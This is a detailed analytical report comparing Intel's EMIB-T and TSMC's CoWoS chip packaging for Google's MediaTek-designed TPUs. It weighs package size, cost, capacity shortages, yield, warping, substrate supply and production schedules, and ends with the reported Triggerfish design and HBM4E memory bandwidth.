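Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's EMIB-T can scale to a package of 120 by 180 millimetres with more than 38 bridges and over 12 reticle-sized dies.

Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* gives this as a target for 2028. The phrase "12 reticle-sized dies" is probably also a misunderstanding. Gardner describes dies, including the memory, with a combined area of more than 12 reticles, or around 10,000 square millimetres. For the same year, he gives at least 16 HBM stacks and at least 30 bridges, while Wccftech gives more than 24 stacks and more than 38 bridges.

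The largest package Intel has begun to produce measures about 120 by 120 millimetres and has about 20 bridges. It holds more than nine reticles of compute and memory silicon, according to the abstract of an Intel paper quoted by Mujtaba (2026) in *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits*.

These numbers are not directly comparable with TSMC's because, as GeekRadar points out, Intel counts the area of the dies and memory, while TSMC counts the area of the interposer underneath them. An interposer is normally larger than the total area of the dies on it because the dies have gaps between them.

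| Technology | Stated size | What the size measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | 3.3 reticles | Interposer | In volume production |
| CoWoS-L | 5.5 reticles | Interposer | In volume production |
| CoWoS, future version | 14 reticles | Interposer | Planned for 2028 |
| EMIB-T, 120 by 120 mm | More than 9 reticles | Compute and memory silicon | First batches |
| EMIB-T, 120 by 180 mm | More than 12 reticles | Compute and memory silicon | Planned for 2028 |

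Intel therefore has a clear lead in the size of the packages it has started to make, but not of those it makes in volume. The two companies' plans for 2028 are much closer. TSMC expects its 14-reticle package to hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, which could be about as much silicon as in Intel's package once the gaps between dies are taken into account.

It is also unclear how much of this space Google needs. Ironwood's two compute dies together cover about 1,400 square millimetres, less than two reticles, not counting the memory. Size would be a strong reason to choose EMIB-T only if the new TPU were much larger than Ironwood.

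As part of its longer-term plans, Intel also showed a test package at the conference that measured 240 by 240 millimetres, about 67 times the area of a reticle, but Ahmad and colleagues noticed that the sample on display was badly warped.

### What the packaging costs per chip

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that EMIB packaging costs a few hundred dollars per chip and that CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for a processor in the class of Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports both the estimate and Bernstein's caveat that EMIB has a "lack of an external production track record". Intel has mostly used EMIB for its own products, so there are few outside contracts to check the price against.

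The CoWoS figure is plausible. Live in the Future's *Every AI Chip Needs a $10,000 Package Only One Company Makes* cites TrendForce for a price of nearly $10,000 per CoWoS wafer. Futurum Group puts the total area of Rubin's dies and memory at about 5.3 reticles, so its interposer should be at least about as large as the 69-millimetre square above. At nine or ten per wafer, each would cost about $1,000 to $1,100. This is a rough check because the TrendForce price is secondhand and may not cover the same steps as Bernstein's estimate.

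There is no similar check for EMIB. Intel saves the cost of the interposer but needs a more expensive substrate, and the published estimates don't separate the saving from the added cost. Both of Bernstein's figures are for a chip the size of Rubin, and a smaller TPU would cost less to package with either method.

The saving also depends on yield. Suppose the dies and memory lost with each failed package cost $10,000 and EMIB-T saves $600 per chip. If Intel's yield were six percentage points lower than TSMC's, the wasted parts would cancel the saving.

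### What CoWoS-L does better

CoWoS-L gives engineers more freedom in connecting dies. An EMIB bridge joins two adjacent dies. To connect dies that are further apart, engineers must either run the signals through the substrate, where the wires are wider and less densely packed, or pass them across several bridges. In CoWoS-L, the RDL extends across the whole interposer and can carry these longer connections without using space on the bridges. Shilov calls it "fundamentally superior" to an organic substrate for dense wiring across a package.

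This matters less if a chip mainly moves data between neighbouring parts. 龙 quotes an independent analyst, known as Nutty, who argues that Humufish seems designed for inference and AI agents, so its data probably flows in a fairly regular pattern. In that case, Google would gain little by paying for flexible wiring across the whole package. The argument is reasonable, but Nutty is inferring the data flow from the chip's apparent purpose, and Google hasn't published the chip's layout.

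TSMC is also ahead in some of the components it can build into a package. Its capacitors use deep trenches in the silicon, which give them a large surface in a small area. Hu and colleagues reported a capacitance density of 1,100 nanofarads per square millimetre in 2023, more than twice the 500 that Intel reported for its bridges in 2026. Intel has described a design with more than 2,500, but Ahmad and colleagues have not seen it in any shipping EMIB product. They also say TSMC has made more progress on building voltage regulators into the package and on bridges that contain working circuits as well as wires.

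CoWoS-L's biggest advantage is probably its production record with large AI chips. TSMC has made CoWoS packages in volume since 2012 and CoWoS-L since 2024. In August 2026, a TSMC vice president said yields for the 5.5-reticle version were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI products, according to TrendForce.

Intel has used EMIB in volume since 2017. At the December briefing, it said it had shipped more than 150 million products with either EMIB-M, a version of EMIB with capacitors in the bridge, or Foveros, its method for stacking dies. That total doesn't include EMIB-T.

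## Why would Google move packaging away from TSMC?

Google has not publicly explained the reported order, but analysts and the press suggest four reasons: TSMC is short of packaging capacity, Intel is cheaper, a second supplier would give Google more bargaining power, and Intel can package chips outside Taiwan. The shortage is the best documented and probably the main reason. The move would be risky because Intel's EMIB-T has only just entered production, while TSMC already makes CoWoS-L in volume.

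### How short is TSMC's packaging capacity?

The shortage goes back to at least 2023, when TSMC said it could make enough dies but was struggling to meet demand for CoWoS, according to I/O Fund's *Intel vs TSMC*. On June 4, 2026, four days before The Information's report, C.C. Wei told TSMC's shareholders, "It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand." Tom's Hardware, which quotes the remark, interprets it as referring to TSMC's chips in general.

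On July 16 he was more specific, saying that tight packaging supply was limiting customers' growth. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about EMIB-T. He added that he hoped the technology would succeed and take some of the load off TSMC.

But less than a month later, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, Jun He, said the company had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was "getting very close" to meeting demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If so, the packaging shortage could be over by 2028. On its October call, however, TSMC said demand still exceeded supply across its whole business, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. Wei had said in July that he expected demand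 to stay strong until 2029 or 2030.

The trade press measures CoWoS capacity in wafers a month, counting the wafers on which TSMC assembles packages rather than those it cuts into dies. Taiwan's Commercial Times put capacity at 75,000 to 80,000 in late 2025 and reported a target of up to 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025). Goldman Sachs, cited by I/O Fund, estimates that capacity will more than triple between 2025 and 2027. If that applies to the monthly rate at the end of each year, TSMC would reach at least 225,000 by late 2027. On the July call, TSMC described plans for new factories but gave no monthly figure for 2028.

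Packaging three million TPUs would take 10 to 20 percent of the monthly capacity TSMC was aiming for by the end of 2026. If each interposer were the size of the one in TSMC's 2023 test package, about 20 would fit on a wafer, and the order would need 12,500 wafers a month for a year. With the largest interposers now in production, it would need at least 25,000 a month.

Other buyers have already claimed most of that capacity. Nvidia accounts for about 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD together account for another 26 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves 14 percent, or about 17,500 wafers a month at the end-of-2026 target, for everyone else, including MediaTek.

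Google's share is larger than these figures suggest, because Broadcom also buys packaging for the TPUs it supplies. The research group Epoch AI instead counts CoWoS use by chip designer. According to I/O Fund, it lists Google among four companies that together took about 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Google is therefore already a major CoWoS customer, but the TPUs it develops with MediaTek have to compete for the fairly small amount of capacity that remains.

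MediaTek reportedly tried to get more capacity from TSMC. In December 2025, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that the company had doubled its 2026 allocation for Google's chips to 20,000 wafers, and might negotiate for more than 150,000 in 2027, when it expected to make the chip then called v8e. By May 2026, TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Adopts Dual Packaging Strategy With Intel EMIB, TSMC CoWoS* (2026) was relaying reports that v8e would use EMIB. A shortage of capacity at TSMC would explain this. But the December report also said that TSMC was planning the increase, so MediaTek may have had other reasons for turning to Intel.

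### Why order two years ahead?

A chip company can't change packaging suppliers at short notice, because the package affects the design of the chip. Engineers have to decide early where to put the connections on each die and how to deliver power to it. The supplier then has to test whether the assembly survives heat and mechanical stress.

Jun He's timetable is probably a better guide to when a customer must choose a packaging supplier than Wei's statement in July that choosing a manufacturing partner took about five years. Wei was talking about chipmaking, and packaging is quicker. TSMC plans to publish the technical conditions for a new package six quarters before mass production and to fix the scope of testing one year before. Six quarters before early 2028 is the third quarter of 2026, so a customer that wanted an alternative to CoWoS for 2028 would have had to decide at about the time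 of the reported order.

The cost of testing a new supplier is mostly fixed, so it matters less to a company that buys millions of chips. If qualifying Intel's packaging cost $200 million, a company buying 3 million TPUs would pay about $67 per chip, while one buying 100,000 would pay $2,000. The large buyer also loses more if packaging runs short, because it has bought more dies and memory that would sit unused.

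TSMC doesn't build all the capacity its customers ask for. Wei said on the July call that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC makes its own, more careful estimate. This is sensible, since TSMC would be left with any empty factories, but even a customer with an accurate forecast may not get all the capacity it needs. Intel's packaging lines have spare capacity, according to Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Challenges TSMC’s CoWoS as America’s Answer*.

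### Intel's packaging doesn't relieve the wafer shortage

TSMC is also short of the wafers it cuts into dies. In November 2025, Wei told the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that capacity for advanced chips was "about three times short" of demand.

Google can make only as many TPUs as its scarcest input allows. Suppose TSMC could supply dies for 4 million TPUs but package only 3 million. If Intel offered to package another 3 million, Google could make only 1 million more TPUs before running out of dies. If TSMC could supply dies for only 3 million, Intel's offer would not increase the number of TPUs Google could make.

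This also explains why Wei can welcome a competitor. He said on the July call that wafers and packaging were "two different things" and that wafers made up most of TSMC's business. Customers buy fewer wafers when they can't get enough packaging, so Intel's packaging of TPUs may help TSMC sell more wafers.

Some packaging work may already be moving from TSMC to Intel. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) cites an August report in Economic Daily News, based on unnamed sources, that work for customers shared by the two companies was spilling over to Intel's plants in Malaysia. Analysts pointed to about $1.3 billion of HBM shipped to Malaysia, where they believe only Intel can build it into chips at scale. The shipments are consistent with such a shift, but they don't show whose chips the memory was for, and Intel could have wanted it for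 its own products.

By 2028, memory or substrates may be scarcer than CoWoS. Jun He named both as the likely bottlenecks of the next few years. Intel's packaging doesn't ease either shortage, and it needs a more complicated substrate than CoWoS does, so Google would partly be exchanging a shortage of CoWoS for a shortage of substrates.

### TSMC's reported yield trouble

In late August 2026, the trade publication EE Times reported that TSMC was having trouble joining AI chips to HBM, and that this gave Intel a chance to win customers. Design & Reuse's *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* reproduces the opening of the article, which relies on Neil Shah, co-founder of the market research firm Counterpoint Research, and other analysts. Shah said TSMC's CoWoS packaging had become a production bottleneck and that its silicon interposers brought "yield risk" and high scrap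 costs.

This is weak evidence of an actual yield problem. Shah describes a risk of large interposers and gives no yield figure in the quoted passage. The summary of Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) also lists defects as a general drawback of "massive silicon interposers". CoWoS-L, which Google reportedly uses, no longer has a single large piece of silicon.

TSMC's figures suggest that yield is more likely a reason for Google to stay than to leave. About two weeks before the EE Times article, Jun He reported a yield of more than 98 percent for the largest CoWoS packages. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that Wei told investors in October that yields were very good and customers were satisfied. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but its numbers were at least for products in volume production. At 98 percent, it would lose 60,000 out of every 3 million packages, and Intel would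 have to do very well to match that with a new technology.

### Cost

If EMIB-T saved about $600 a chip, in line with Bernstein's estimates for a larger processor, Google would save $1.8 billion on 3 million TPUs. That is enough to matter even to Google, but the savings depend on Intel's yield coming close to TSMC's, as TrendForce also notes.

The cost saving alone wouldn't explain the timing very well, because EMIB has avoided the cost of an interposer since 2017, yet Google kept using CoWoS. EMIB-T can now supply HBM4 with enough power, and CoWoS has become hard to get. The saving probably made Intel's offer more attractive once Google was looking for capacity.

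### Bargaining power

A company with only one supplier has little bargaining power. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so it could afford to lower its prices if it had to. But *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC has instead become more explicit about its own bargaining power. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't exploit its position with sudden price increases, since its customers have to succeed too.

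A threat to leave is not worth much during a shortage. If Google gives up some of its CoWoS capacity, TSMC can sell it to Nvidia or another customer in the queue. Google would also still need TSMC's wafers, so it couldn't afford a serious quarrel. (Wei has said that TSMC doesn't "play favorites" among customers when capacity is tight, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.)

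A second supplier may still improve Google's position over time. Industry analysts cited by TrendForce in May argued that using both technologies could help MediaTek secure priority for CoWoS as well. They didn't explain how, but TSMC might offer better terms to keep a fast-growing customer. This would matter more once TSMC has caught up with demand and needs to fill its new factories.

### Location

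American technology companies have shown interest in Intel partly because the United States has few packaging plants, according to Wccftech. A company that buys dies from TSMC's factory in Arizona may therefore have to send them to Asia for packaging. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, in time to make dies for 2028.

But there is little evidence that Google's TPUs would be packaged in the United States. Intel is expanding its packaging in Korea and Malaysia as well as the United States, according to TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2026), and the reports of spillover from TSMC concern Malaysia. The supply chain would also still run through Taiwan. The Taiwanese company Unimicron is developing substrates for EMIB-T. Two more Taiwanese firms, Powerchip and AP Memory, may be involved, according to Zafar's *Intel’s EMIB-T Packaging Pulls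 Two More Taiwanese Suppliers Into Google’s TPU Orbit*.

Packaging in Malaysia or the United States would protect Google from a disruption at TSMC's packaging plants, such as a fire or a local power failure. It would help little if a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's exports, because Google would soon run out of dies unless they came from Arizona. Location is therefore the weakest of the four explanations, although it may be an added benefit.

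### Could TSMC win the work back?

TSMC's main response is to build more capacity. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on equipment and factories in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent of that for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It is building 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan. In July it announced another $100 billion for advanced chips and packaging in Arizona, but gave no firm schedule. According to AlphaSense, it has also signed an agreement with the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries to add to its packaging supply.

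TSMC is also reportedly developing its own version of Intel's technology. Deep News' *TSMC Develops Rival Chip Packaging Technology to Intel's EMIB* cites a July 30 report in The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that TSMC's engineers were working on a project known internally as "EMIB-like" and had begun discussing it with selected customers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Develops EMIB-like Packaging with Kinsus to Prevent Potential Customer Shift* (2026) reports that the project aims to keep customers from moving to Intel and that the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus is expected to help. This is slightly at odds with Wei's welcome for EMIB-T two weeks earlier, though TSMC may be happy for Intel to take the overflow now without wanting it to keep those customers later.

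The project probably comes too late for the TPUs Google reportedly ordered for 2028. Under its timetable, TSMC would have had to publish the technical conditions around the time the project became known. For TPUs due in early 2028, CoWoS is a more realistic fallback if Intel runs into trouble, and 龙 describes it as Google's backup. Analysts asked Wei in July and October whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver. He made no specific commitment either time, but said TSMC would do what it could to help its customers.

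TSMC's version could remove much of Intel's cost advantage for later TPUs, since it would reportedly work in a similar way. It might not end the shortage, because TSMC would need new production lines and would compete for the same scarce substrates. If TSMC is developing the technology because customers can now go to Intel, Google has a reason to keep giving Intel some work even after TSMC matches its price.

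## Can Intel package three million TPUs by 2028?

Intel may be able to package 3 million TPUs in 2028, but it has not yet shown that it can. It started its first batches of a large EMIB-T package only in late 2026. The outcome depends mostly on how far Intel can improve on the yield reported in May 2026 and how soon production starts.

### How good is the yield?

The most specific public figure comes from *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, a May 3, 2026 post based on what Kuo calls "industry checks". He put EMIB-T's "technology validation yield" at 90 percent, which he considered very positive but reasonable because Intel has experience mass-producing ordinary EMIB. Intel has not confirmed the number.

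According to Kuo, Intel measures itself against a much simpler package, in which a die sits face down on a substrate without bridges or an interposer. Industry yields for that type of package are generally above 98 percent. TSMC's 2026 target for its largest CoWoS packages also started at 98 percent, and in August TSMC said it had passed that.

Raising the yield from 90 to 98 percent means eliminating four out of every five failures. Kuo thinks this is harder than reaching 90 percent in the first place. One reason is the number of parts that have to work. Intel's 80-millimetre package has 12 bridges. If faulty bridge connections were the only cause of failure, a 90 percent yield would mean that about one bridge in 115 failed. For a 98 percent yield, only about one in 600 could fail. Larger packages make this harder still. At the same failure rate, a package with 20 bridges would have a yield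 of just under 97 percent.

Kuo also warns that validation yield is not production yield. Engineers validate a technology on a limited number of packages to find out whether the process works. A factory then has to repeat the process for months, on several machines and with many batches of material. The chip itself may also differ from the one in the tests, and Kuo wrote that some of Humufish's specifications were not yet final. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty too. If Intel had tested 200 packages and 180 had worked, the true yield could easily have been anywhere from 86 to 94 percent. (Kuo doesn't give the number of packages.)

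MediaTek has been more positive. In April, Tsai told investors that he had "no doubt" the company would provide high-yield packaging. In July, MediaTek said the Intel process it uses had already reached a very good yield, according to Liu. In its prepared remarks for the July call, MediaTek was a little more cautious, saying the second chip's yield and reliability were "on track" for high-volume production in 2028. That means yield was where the company had planned at that stage, which could be well below the level it needs in production.

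The July statement is good evidence that development was going well, because MediaTek sees the test results and would have to answer to investors if it misled them. But the company gave no yield figure, and Kuo had already called 90 percent "very positive", so "very good" could mean 90 percent, 95 percent or more.

### What failed packages would cost

To deliver 3 million working TPUs at a yield of 90 percent, Intel would have to start about 3.33 million packages and would lose 333,000 of them. At 98 percent it would start 3.06 million and lose about 61,000. The table also shows how many parts would be lost if each package had two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, like Ironwood, and every failed package lost all of these parts.

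| Packaging yield | Packages started | Packages lost | Compute dies lost | HBM stacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 million | 333,000 | 667,000 | 2.67 million |
| 95% | 3.16 million | 158,000 | 316,000 | 1.26 million |
| 98% | 3.06 million | 61,000 | 122,000 | 490,000 |

Intel solders the dies and memory to the substrate, and manufacturers normally fill the gaps under them with resin to strengthen the joints. A good die is then very difficult to remove and reuse, so one bad connection can waste every part in the package.

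If the parts in each package were worth $10,000, the losses would be $3.3 billion at a 90 percent yield and $600 million at 98 percent. The difference of $2.7 billion is more than the $1.8 billion Google might save by using EMIB-T instead of CoWoS, so Intel's cheaper packaging could cost Google more at a 90 percent yield.

The waste would also use up parts that are already scarce. If each wafer held 100 compute dies, about the most that would fit at Ironwood's die size, the losses would use up nearly 6,700 of TSMC's advanced wafers at a 90 percent yield and about 1,200 at 98 percent. Google could not buy replacements if TSMC and the memory makers had already sold everything they could make.

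These are upper estimates of the losses. The bridges are inside the substrate before Intel attaches any dies, so if inspection catches a fault at that point, Intel loses only the substrate. Kuo's figure doesn't distinguish between early and late failures. The companies also haven't disclosed who would pay for the lost parts. Kuo argues that yield is Google's problem in any case, because low cost is its main advantage over Nvidia.

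### Memory, warping and substrates

In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that SK hynix was testing its memory with Intel's EMIB packaging. An HBM stack consists of very thin dies joined by tiny vertical connections, and the heat of soldering or a slight bend in the package can damage the stack. A memory maker therefore needs to know that its stacks still run at full speed after another company attaches them. Testing also helps the companies determine whether the memory or the packaging caused a failure.

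Intel said at its December 4 briefing that it had completed validation of HBM from all three memory makers, according to the headline of 권's report on the event. The claim comes from Intel rather than SK hynix, and validation doesn't guarantee that there will be enough memory to buy.

Warping may be a more persistent problem. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while a typical organic substrate expands by around 15. Intel solders the dies to the substrate at well over 200 degrees, and the substrate then shrinks more than the dies as the package cools. For a die 26 millimetres wide, the difference at each edge would be about 30 micrometres over 200 degrees of cooling, and the bumps on Intel's Granite Rapids processors are only 45 micrometres apart. Since the solder holds the two materials together, the package bends. Some joints may then pull apart, while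 others press together and cause short circuits.

Warping is worse in large packages. At the same curvature, the height of the bend increases with the square of the package's width, so a 120-millimetre package would bend 2.25 times as far out of flat as an 80-millimetre one. Google hasn't published the size of Humufish's package, but Tsai said on MediaTek's April call that it was fair to expect the second chip to be "much stronger" and bigger than the first. Manufacturers can reduce warping with a metal frame or a stiffer substrate, but either adds cost.

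A shortage of substrates could limit output even if Intel's assembly lines worked perfectly. Kuo wrote in May that the number of finished Humufish chips would depend on both EMIB-T and substrate supply. TSMC's head of packaging has also named substrates as a likely bottleneck for the industry.

At a packaging yield of 90 percent, Intel would need about 93,000 of its substrate panels to package 3 million good TPUs if each package measured 80 millimetres, or 208,000 if each measured 120 millimetres. If a fifth of the larger substrates failed inspection before assembly, it would need 260,000.

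On October 20, *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) relayed market reports of a possible delay. The reference to glass is puzzling, because other accounts of EMIB-T describe an organic substrate. A glass core would help with warping, because glass is stiffer than organic material and manufacturers can make it expand at a rate closer to silicon's. But glass is brittle, and the industry has little experience using it in volume. The reports may refer to a change of material, or more loosely to the glass cloth that reinforces organic substrates.

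In July, MediaTek's board approved a financing budget of up to $5 billion, partly to secure supply chain capacity. The company later raised $3.9 billion through convertible bonds, with Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, among the investors, according to TVBS's *聯發科法說／首款AI加速器9月出貨！Q4估進帳790億、挑戰2218億新高*. Tsai said this would help secure important components. MediaTek hasn't said how much of the money will go towards substrates for the second chip.

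### Has Humufish slipped?

*2Q26 財報預覽* (2026), a note from the Taiwanese brokerage KGI, identifies Humufish as MediaTek's main AI chip after the one now in production. If that is right, MediaTek's statements about its second AI chip give Humufish's schedule.

In October 2025, Tsai said the project would start bringing in revenue in 2028, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). On the April 2026 call, MediaTek set a target of starting mass production by the end of 2027. Digital Citizen's *MediaTek’s EMIB T decision gives Intel a major packaging win*, an account of a Goldman Sachs conference in early June, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and the fourth quarter of 2027 for mass production. MediaTek disputed this account, at least its claim that the chip would use only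 EMIB-T. In a July 23 note, KGI still expected mass production to begin in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Eight days later, MediaTek spoke of "high volume production in 2028" and no longer mentioned 2027. On October 30, it said large-scale production would start in the first quarter of 2028.

These statements don't necessarily mean that the chip was delayed. Mass production could begin in December 2027 and reach large volumes in February 2028, which would fit everything MediaTek has said. But if the October date refers to the same milestone as the April one, the chip has been delayed by about a quarter. Liu reports that MediaTek told investors in October that the first quarter of 2028 "remains on track", but MediaTek could have said this even if it had already moved the date.

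Sina reports a later schedule based on the July call, with initial production in 2028 and volume production later that year. This would be a longer delay, but the article's dates are unreliable. Sina reports that MediaTek's first AI chip would enter mass production in the second quarter of 2026, while MediaTek said on that call that it would be the fourth.

The second explanation in October's delay reports, besides substrates, was that Google was revising the chip's design. If tape-out was due by the end of the year, a revision in October would have come very late. Changes before tape-out mostly take engineering time, but later changes may require the factory to make new masks and test chips, which can add months.

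MediaTek's share price fell on the day of the October call to its lowest level since early August, more than 30 percent below its peak. 三立新聞網's *魏哲家曾盼台積電追上「它」！聯發科法說當日重挫 網笑CC金口成真* (2026) attributes the fall partly to doubts about packaging yield and partly to a slump in American technology stocks. The whole Taiwanese market also fell sharply that day, so the share price is poor evidence that EMIB-T was in trouble.

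A few days later, MediaTek announced that it had hired Navid Shahriari, a former executive vice president at Intel with 37 years of experience in semiconductors and packaging. 三立新聞網's *聯發科強攻AI先進封裝！重金挖角英特爾退休老將 出任資深副總* (2026) links the appointment to MediaTek's efforts to overcome yield problems and start volume production of its next products. He should be useful to MediaTek whether or not the project is behind schedule, since few people outside Intel know Intel's packaging well.

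MediaTek has some credibility on schedules. In July it said production of its first AI chip would begin in the fourth quarter, and initial shipments began in September. But that chip is an easier test, because Google's eighth-generation TPUs reportedly use CoWoS-L, which TSMC was already making in volume.

### How many packages a month?

The start date matters because no factory reaches full output on its first day. Suppose that Intel's output rises steadily from zero to its full rate over six months, and that it has to deliver 3 million good packages by the end of 2028. The rate it needs depends heavily on when it starts:

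| Production starts | Good packages needed per month at full rate |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | 250,000 |
| January 2028 | 333,000 |
| April 2028 | 500,000 |
| July 2028 | 1,000,000 |

If Intel installed enough equipment for a January start but production began in April, it would deliver only about 2 million TPUs in 2028, and Google would get the other million in 2029. A slip from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first quarter of 2028, the most that MediaTek's statements suggest, would be easier to absorb, though Intel would need about a third more monthly capacity.

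It is unclear whether Intel has this much capacity. Press reports describe spare capacity on its packaging lines, and Intel is expanding in Malaysia, Korea and the United States. But spare capacity for ordinary EMIB may not be suitable for EMIB-T, which needs different bridges and substrates. Reports of Google's order don't name the plants that would do the work or say how much of it partner companies might take on.

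A few million packages a year would not be unusual for Intel, which has already shipped many products with EMIB-M and Foveros. That volume would be more unusual for large AI packages, particularly for outside customers. As of June 2026, no outside company had been named as producing an AI chip in volume with EMIB. When Intel packages its own processors, it can adjust the die, the substrate and the assembly process together. For a TPU, it must use dies from TSMC and memory from other companies, and Intel alone can't change either.

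Intel could learn a lot by making other EMIB-T products before Humufish. The headline of 권's December report puts full-scale production of EMIB-T in 2027, but Taipei Times (2026) reported in August that volume production was expected to begin in 2028. A 2027 start could give Intel several months of production experience before Humufish arrives in quantity. If production starts in 2028, Humufish may be among the first large EMIB-T products, and Intel would find many of the remaining faults while packaging Google's chips.

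TSMC also has some control over how many TPUs Intel can package, since it is expected to make the dies. Kuo reported in May that TSMC was still deciding how much of its advanced wafer capacity to give Humufish in the second half of 2027. One reason was that TSMC still hoped to win the packaging work, although Kuo thought this unlikely because Google had deliberately chosen another supplier. TSMC also wanted to see how many packages Intel could actually produce, so that it didn't use scarce wafers for dies that Intel couldn't package.

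Advanced wafers take several months to make, so TSMC would have to start the dies for January 2028 by about the autumn of 2027, when Intel would have little or no production record with Humufish. If TSMC were cautious and made enough dies for only 2 million TPUs, Intel could package no more than that, however good its yield. Strong results from Intel in the first half of 2027 would therefore be especially valuable to Google.

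If Intel fell short, Google's obvious fallback would be TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Tom's Hardware reported in June that CoWoS lines were sold out through 2027. Some capacity might be available in 2028, but Google would need to reserve it and prepare a CoWoS version of the chip long before it knew whether Intel had fallen short.

### Would Google combine the two companies' packaging?

In December 2026, reports from Taiwan suggested that Google and MediaTek might use both TSMC and Intel for packaging. Violante (2026), in *Google e MediaTek, packaging chip IA tra TSMC e EMIB T di Intel*, writes that MediaTek is considering combining the two companies' approaches for a better balance, and lists yield, warping and cost as the reasons. She attributes this to a leak in the Taiwanese press. Her article is a secondhand account of a rumour and much weaker evidence than MediaTek's statements on its earnings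 calls.

Google could split the packaging, with TSMC using CoWoS for some of the TPUs and Intel using EMIB-T for the rest. This would make Google less exposed to a failure at either company, but MediaTek would have to design and test two versions of the package. The vertical connections in EMIB-T make that work somewhat easier.

It could also mean that both companies work on the same package. TSMC might, for example, join some of the dies into a module, which Intel would then mount on an EMIB-T substrate with the memory. Intel would have fewer parts to attach, and TSMC could test each module before sending it to Intel. But every TPU would then need packaging capacity at both companies, and a failure at Intel would destroy a more expensive component. Violante's term "hybrid solution" sounds more like this arrangement, although it could also describe splitting the order between the two companies.

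The schedule makes a shared package unlikely for the first Humufish chips. If the companies were still considering the idea in December 2026, TSMC's six-quarter timetable for new packages would put production in about the second quarter of 2028 at the earliest. That is later than the date MediaTek reaffirmed in October. Splitting the order between EMIB-T and the existing CoWoS-L would be quicker, and a shared package would be more realistic for a later chip.

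## What is Triggerfish designed to do?

Analysts describe Triggerfish as a version of Humufish for AI agents and reinforcement learning, with more SRAM, faster HBM and an extra die. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the model's weights according to the results. Digital Citizen's *Google Reportedly Plans TPUv9 Chip With MediaTek for Next-Generation AI Agents* points out that Google has not confirmed the chip. *MediaTek, Google reportedly deepen ASIC ties as SerDes race hits 448G* (Liu, 2026) attributes the information about it to "market talk".

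### The reported changes

Almost everything known about the design comes from two analysts' notes, Ming-Chi Kuo's post of June 22 and a FundaAI note reported by Mujtaba. 凤凰网科技's *郭明錤：谷歌深化与联发科合作，开发升级版TPU押注AI智能体* (2026) gives the fullest account of Kuo's post. It reports that Kuo relied on his own industry survey and wrote only that the code name "may" be Triggerfish.

| | Humufish | Triggerfish, according to Kuo | Triggerfish, according to FundaAI |
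|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Amount not reported | Two to three times as much | Two to three times as much |
| HBM | HBM4 | HBM4E | HBM4E |
| Added die | None reported | "Simulation die" | CPU tile |
| Purpose of the added die | – | Mainly reinforcement learning and agents; possibly also managing the TPU and switching between training and inference | Switching between training and inference |
| Start of production | Third quarter of 2027 (FundaAI) | Late 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

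Both analysts describe an additional die that helps the chip switch between training and inference. Kuo also says the chip would ease the "CPU wall" and the "memory wall", according to The Tech Outlook's *Google TPU v9 Triggerfish With MediaTek Tipped*. These are the delays when an AI chip waits for an ordinary processor or for data from memory. A CPU inside the package would be an obvious way to reduce the wait for a processor, so "simulation die" and "CPU tile" are probably two names for one part. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* lists them as separate additions, but it seems to have combined the two analysts' notes, neither of which reportedly described two extra dies.

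It matters which description is more accurate because a CPU can run ordinary software, including the programs an AI agent calls. A simple controller could switch the chip between modes but couldn't run such software. Neither account gives the number of processor cores or the amount of their memory.

The agreement on SRAM and HBM4E makes those details more credible, but not as much as independent confirmation would, because analysts who follow the same suppliers may well have heard them from the same people.

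### How memory speed limits text generation

The move to HBM4E is the easiest change to put numbers on. A memory stack's bandwidth, the amount of data it can supply each second, is:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = bus width in bits × data rate in gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

A memory stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. An HBM4 stack with 2,048 connections running at 8 gigabits a second supplies about 2.05 terabytes a second. An HBM4E stack with the same number of connections supplies about 3.07 terabytes a second at 12 gigabits a second, and would supply about 4.1 at 16, the highest speed in Intel's simulations of EMIB-T.

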